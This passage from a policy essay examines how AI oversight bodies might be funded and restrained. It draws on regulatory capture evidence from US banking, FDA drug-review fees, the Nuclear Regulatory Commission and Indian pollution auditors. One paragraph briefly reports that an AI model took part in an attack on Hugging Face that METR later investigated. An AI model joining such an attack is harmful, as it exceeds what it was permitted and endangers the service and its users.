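Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice when a private regulator isn't achieving the required outcome. The government can do this for fraudulent payments, because they happen every day. But suppose the outcome is avoiding a serious AI accident, and each developer has a 1 percent chance of having one each year under a strict overseer and a 2 percent chance under a lax one. If each overseer has five clients, the strict one has a 78 percent chance of getting through five years without an accident, and the lax one has a 60 percent chance. Each will probably have a perfect record when its licence comes up for renewal.

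The government would then have to judge overseers by the quality of their tests, which is also hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that assessors still struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to.

American banking provides the best evidence on what happens when firms can choose their supervisor. A bank can take a federal or state charter, which affects who supervises it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues, studied state-chartered banks that state and federal examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed timetable, so the same bank faced both under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed where the gap between state and federal ratings was wider.

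This shows that supervisors differ, but not that banks seek out the lenient ones. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in 2014 that banks got better ratings after switching supervisors but later failed more often than other banks with the same ratings, apparently because the new supervisors had been too generous. In one notorious case, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in March 2007, ten months before Bank of America agreed to rescue it. Congress abolished the office in its 2010 financial reforms.

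Ball's safeguard is collective punishment. If an overseer proves negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose a lax overseer saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost the developer $200 million. The lax overseer is worth choosing if its chance of losing its licence is below 10 percent a year. Suppose also that each client has a 3 percent chance per year of a disaster that exposes the overseer's negligence.

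| Developers using the lax overseer | Chance it loses its licence, if the commission always acts | Chance if the commission acts half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 8.7% |

A fourth developer would do better to stay away if the commission always acts, but all six can join and still gain if it acts only half the time. The commission will find it harder to act as more developers join, because revoking the overseer's licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. A commission could make the threat more believable by limiting how many leading developers one overseer may certify.

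A simpler answer is to keep private overseers but take away the firms' choice. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than an AI model's hidden abilities. Even so, this is the most encouraging evidence for private oversight, and it comes from a system in which firms don't choose their overseer.

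### Who pays

CAISI gets its money from general taxation, which leaves it independent of the AI companies but short of funds. The alternative is to charge the companies. The leading developers could easily afford the fees, and taxpayers would no longer pay to oversee a danger that the companies create.

Charging fees can change who holds power over a regulator, depending on who sets them and whether firms can leave.

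| Regulator | Who pays | Who decides the total | Can a firm avoid the regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for drug review | Drug companies and taxpayers | Congress, after the FDA negotiates with the industry | No, if it wants to sell in the United States |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Almost entirely reactor owners and other licence holders | Congress, every year | No, if it wants to run a reactor |
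| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks | The banks | The office itself | Yes, by taking a state charter |

Fees weaken a legislature's control most when the regulator can set and spend them without an annual appropriation, as the Comptroller's office can. Congress then can't punish the office by cutting its budget. Even where Congress keeps that power, it has less reason to look for waste when taxpayers don't provide the money. The companies that pay the fees do some of that checking instead. They are few and well informed, so they are likely to notice an inflated bill, but they will object just as strongly to a thorough review that serves the public.

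#### Drug approval since 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, on condition that it met deadlines. The fees helped the FDA increase its medical and scientific reviewers by 77 percent, according to a 2002 GAO report. The median approval time for a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The law also required the FDA to keep spending its ordinary appropriation on drug review, and the GAO found that this left fewer resources for its other work.

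The safety record is harder to interpret. The GAO reported that safety problems led companies to withdraw 3.1 percent of new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5 percent of those approved from 1993 to 2000. With a few hundred drugs in all, that difference could easily be chance. More worryingly, Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found the pattern again in a larger study in 2012.

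If the pattern is real, the deadlines are a more likely cause than the fees. A reviewer facing a deadline may skip a check no matter who pays her salary. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had gained patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and had lost them at most about 56,000 through drugs that later proved unsafe.

The companies' influence over the fee arrangement is easier to document. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, points out that the FDA negotiates with drug companies every five years over how it will use their fees. The companies receive regular reports on the spending and on whether the FDA met its deadlines, and they meet the agency far more often than the public does. The institute cites an estimate that fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work, but that figure fits drug review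 better than the whole agency, which gets closer to half of its money from fees.

#### Nuclear and bank regulators

Since 1991 Congress has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover all or nearly all of its budget from the industry, with some exceptions. The commission charges applicants roughly $300 per hour of review and collects the rest through annual fees on existing licence holders.

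The commission charges by the hour but gains no money by working slowly, because Congress fixes the total. An extra hour on one application only moves part of the bill from the other licence holders to the applicant. The charges burden newcomers, who must pay for a long review before they have anything to sell. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower rate for applicants with advanced reactor designs, and small AI developers would need similar relief. It is difficult to tell whether the fees have made the commission stricter or more lenient, because every American power reactor pays them and there is no comparison group.

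In banking, Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela found in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014) that banks that paid more in supervisory fees got more lenient supervision and took more risk. They separated the effect of fees from the effect of bank size by using published fee schedules, whose rates change abruptly at particular sizes. The Office of Thrift Supervision fits the pattern. It received 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from Washington Mutual, which became the largest bank failure in American history in 2008.

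An AI overseer funded equally by six developers would get about 17 percent of its income from each. If a developer could take its money to a rival overseer, the overseer's head would have a strong reason to keep it happy. Niskanen expected heads who seek the largest budget to produce too much government, but here such a head would supervise too little. If developers couldn't leave and the overseer set its own fees, the same ambition would lead to longer reviews and bigger bills.

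Both dangers shrink if Congress sets the total, a formula divides it among developers, and no developer can reduce its share by switching overseers. Companies would still have some influence through Congress. Dickinson lists fast innovation, gaps in regulators' knowledge and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and all three apply to AI.

An overseer may need computing power and AI models from the companies, as well as money. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. The inquiry ran on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An investigator that depends on such gifts might find the next one harder to get after a harsh report, though this doesn't show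 that METR went easy on OpenAI. Paying for the same inquiry would have used up at least 4 percent of CAISI's appropriation for 2026. AI Now adds that the main American providers of cloud computing, which evaluators need, also sell AI products that require oversight.

An overseer that is independent of the companies still needs an incentive to be diligent. In the mathematical model from *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), regulators do their job reliably only if the government rewards them for it or they have a valuable reputation to protect. A tax-funded office that gets the same budget whatever it finds has neither incentive unless its sponsor watches its work.

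### Rewards for saving and limits on growth

Legislators who fear a bloated overseer have several ways to restrain it. Most were designed for agencies whose output someone can count.

An agency that may keep unspent money has less reason to waste it at the end of the fiscal year, as the Justice Department's information technology projects suggest. Such a rule would suit an AI overseer, whose workload depends on when companies finish their models. But the agency has to trust its sponsor not to take the savings back. Britain let departments carry unspent money forward from the late 1990s until 2010, when the Treasury announced that it would cancel what they had saved.

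Letting officials profit from savings, as Niskanen proposed, is riskier. Suppose an overseer runs 20 evaluations a year at $500,000 each and may keep half of whatever it saves. If it cuts each evaluation to $300,000 by dropping the hardest tests, it saves $4 million and keeps $2 million. Congress still sees 20 evaluations, and since serious accidents are rare, several years may pass before anyone notices the difference. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest. Limiting such rewards to savings that can't affect the quality of testing, such as those from cheaper offices, would be safer.

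A sunset clause closes an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had copied it within a few years. About a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs because reviewing agencies took a lot of legislators' time and led them to close few important ones.

A sunset clause can even help an agency grow, by Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning, because legislators who want to keep the agency will accept a larger budget if refusing would close it. The FDA's fee law expires every five years, and in 2017 the agency warned that thousands of staff would receive layoff notices if Congress didn't renew it in time. Congress renewed it on terms the FDA had negotiated with the industry.

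The effect of a sunset clause on an AI overseer depends largely on what developers may do if the agency closes. If the law still forbids them to release a model without approval, they will lobby for renewal on almost any terms, but if they can then release models freely, they need only persuade enough legislators to let the agency lapse. A sunset on one power, such as the power to halt a model in an emergency, would force a debate without risking the closure of the whole agency.

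Outside cost review works better when nobody can measure safety, because reviewers can still check what the agency pays for staff and computing, though they can't judge how many evaluations are enough. A Pentagon office has made independent estimates of the cost of new weapons since the early 1970s, but weapons programmes still often go over budget.

A sponsor needs its own technical staff to judge how much testing is enough. A few people who had run evaluations themselves could tell a committee whether a job needs 40 experts or 200, and which tests the agency had quietly dropped. In Breton and Wintrobe's terms, they would lower the cost of monitoring, so a sensible sponsor would do more of it. They could also tell Congress if the overseer were too small, without asking for money for themselves. Congress had such staff in its Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it closed the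 office to save about $20 million a year. A new office could be closed too, and it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the overseer and the companies.

### Paying for capacity that may sit idle

All these limits rest on the assumption that an overseer with little to do is wasting money. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should deliberately pay for such an overseer. They think AI could transform society within about ten years, nobody yet knows how best to regulate it, and building a competent institution takes a long time. A government that waits until the dangers are obvious may therefore have no one able to respond. They want it to prepare now by collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, building up its own testing and writing definitions that officials can update quickly, while holding off on burdensome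 rules. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and the burden on companies would be very small.

The case for keeping experts in reserve resembles the case for a fire brigade, which nobody considers wasteful just because its crews spend most of the day waiting. But idle experts look the same as the surplus staff in Niskanen's revised theory. The sponsor could tell them apart with an unannounced exercise, in which its technical staff give the overseer a model with known faults and count how many the overseer finds in a week.

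Winter and Bullock also reason that, with so much at stake, virtually anything that slightly improves the outcome is worth its cost. That reasoning gives a sponsor no point at which to stop adding funds. Niskanen expected bureaus to describe their work as a "need" to be met whatever the price, and a budget-seeking overseer could use this argument to do so. The case for spare capacity is stronger when it includes numbers.

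Suppose a small overseer costs $20 million a year and a large one $100 million, and each year there is a 5 percent chance of a crisis that only the large one could prevent. The extra $80 million is worth paying if the crisis would cost more than $1.6 billion. Now suppose the large overseer's idle staff find things to police, as in Ball's story about the California division, and hold up useful products at a cost of $1 billion in every quiet year. The crisis would then have to cost more than $20.6 billion to justify the extra spending.

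In this example, the salaries matter much less than what the spare staff do while they wait. Someone who fears an overseer that is too large should therefore worry most about its powers, and could accept a generous budget for testers who can't delay a release. Winter and Bullock recommend something close to this, but they also want the overseer to have flexible legal authority so it can act quickly in a crisis. Ball objected to this kind of flexibility, pointing out that the California division could have changed its own computing threshold. Congress could give the reserve staff emergency powers that lapse after 90 days unless it votes to extend them.

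People who fear an overseer that is too small usually think a crisis is more likely, or would be worse, than their opponents do. If the yearly chance in the example were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 20, the crisis would have to cost $800 billion to justify the larger overseer, even if its staff never delayed anything. People who agree about what officials want can still disagree about how likely or how bad a crisis would be.
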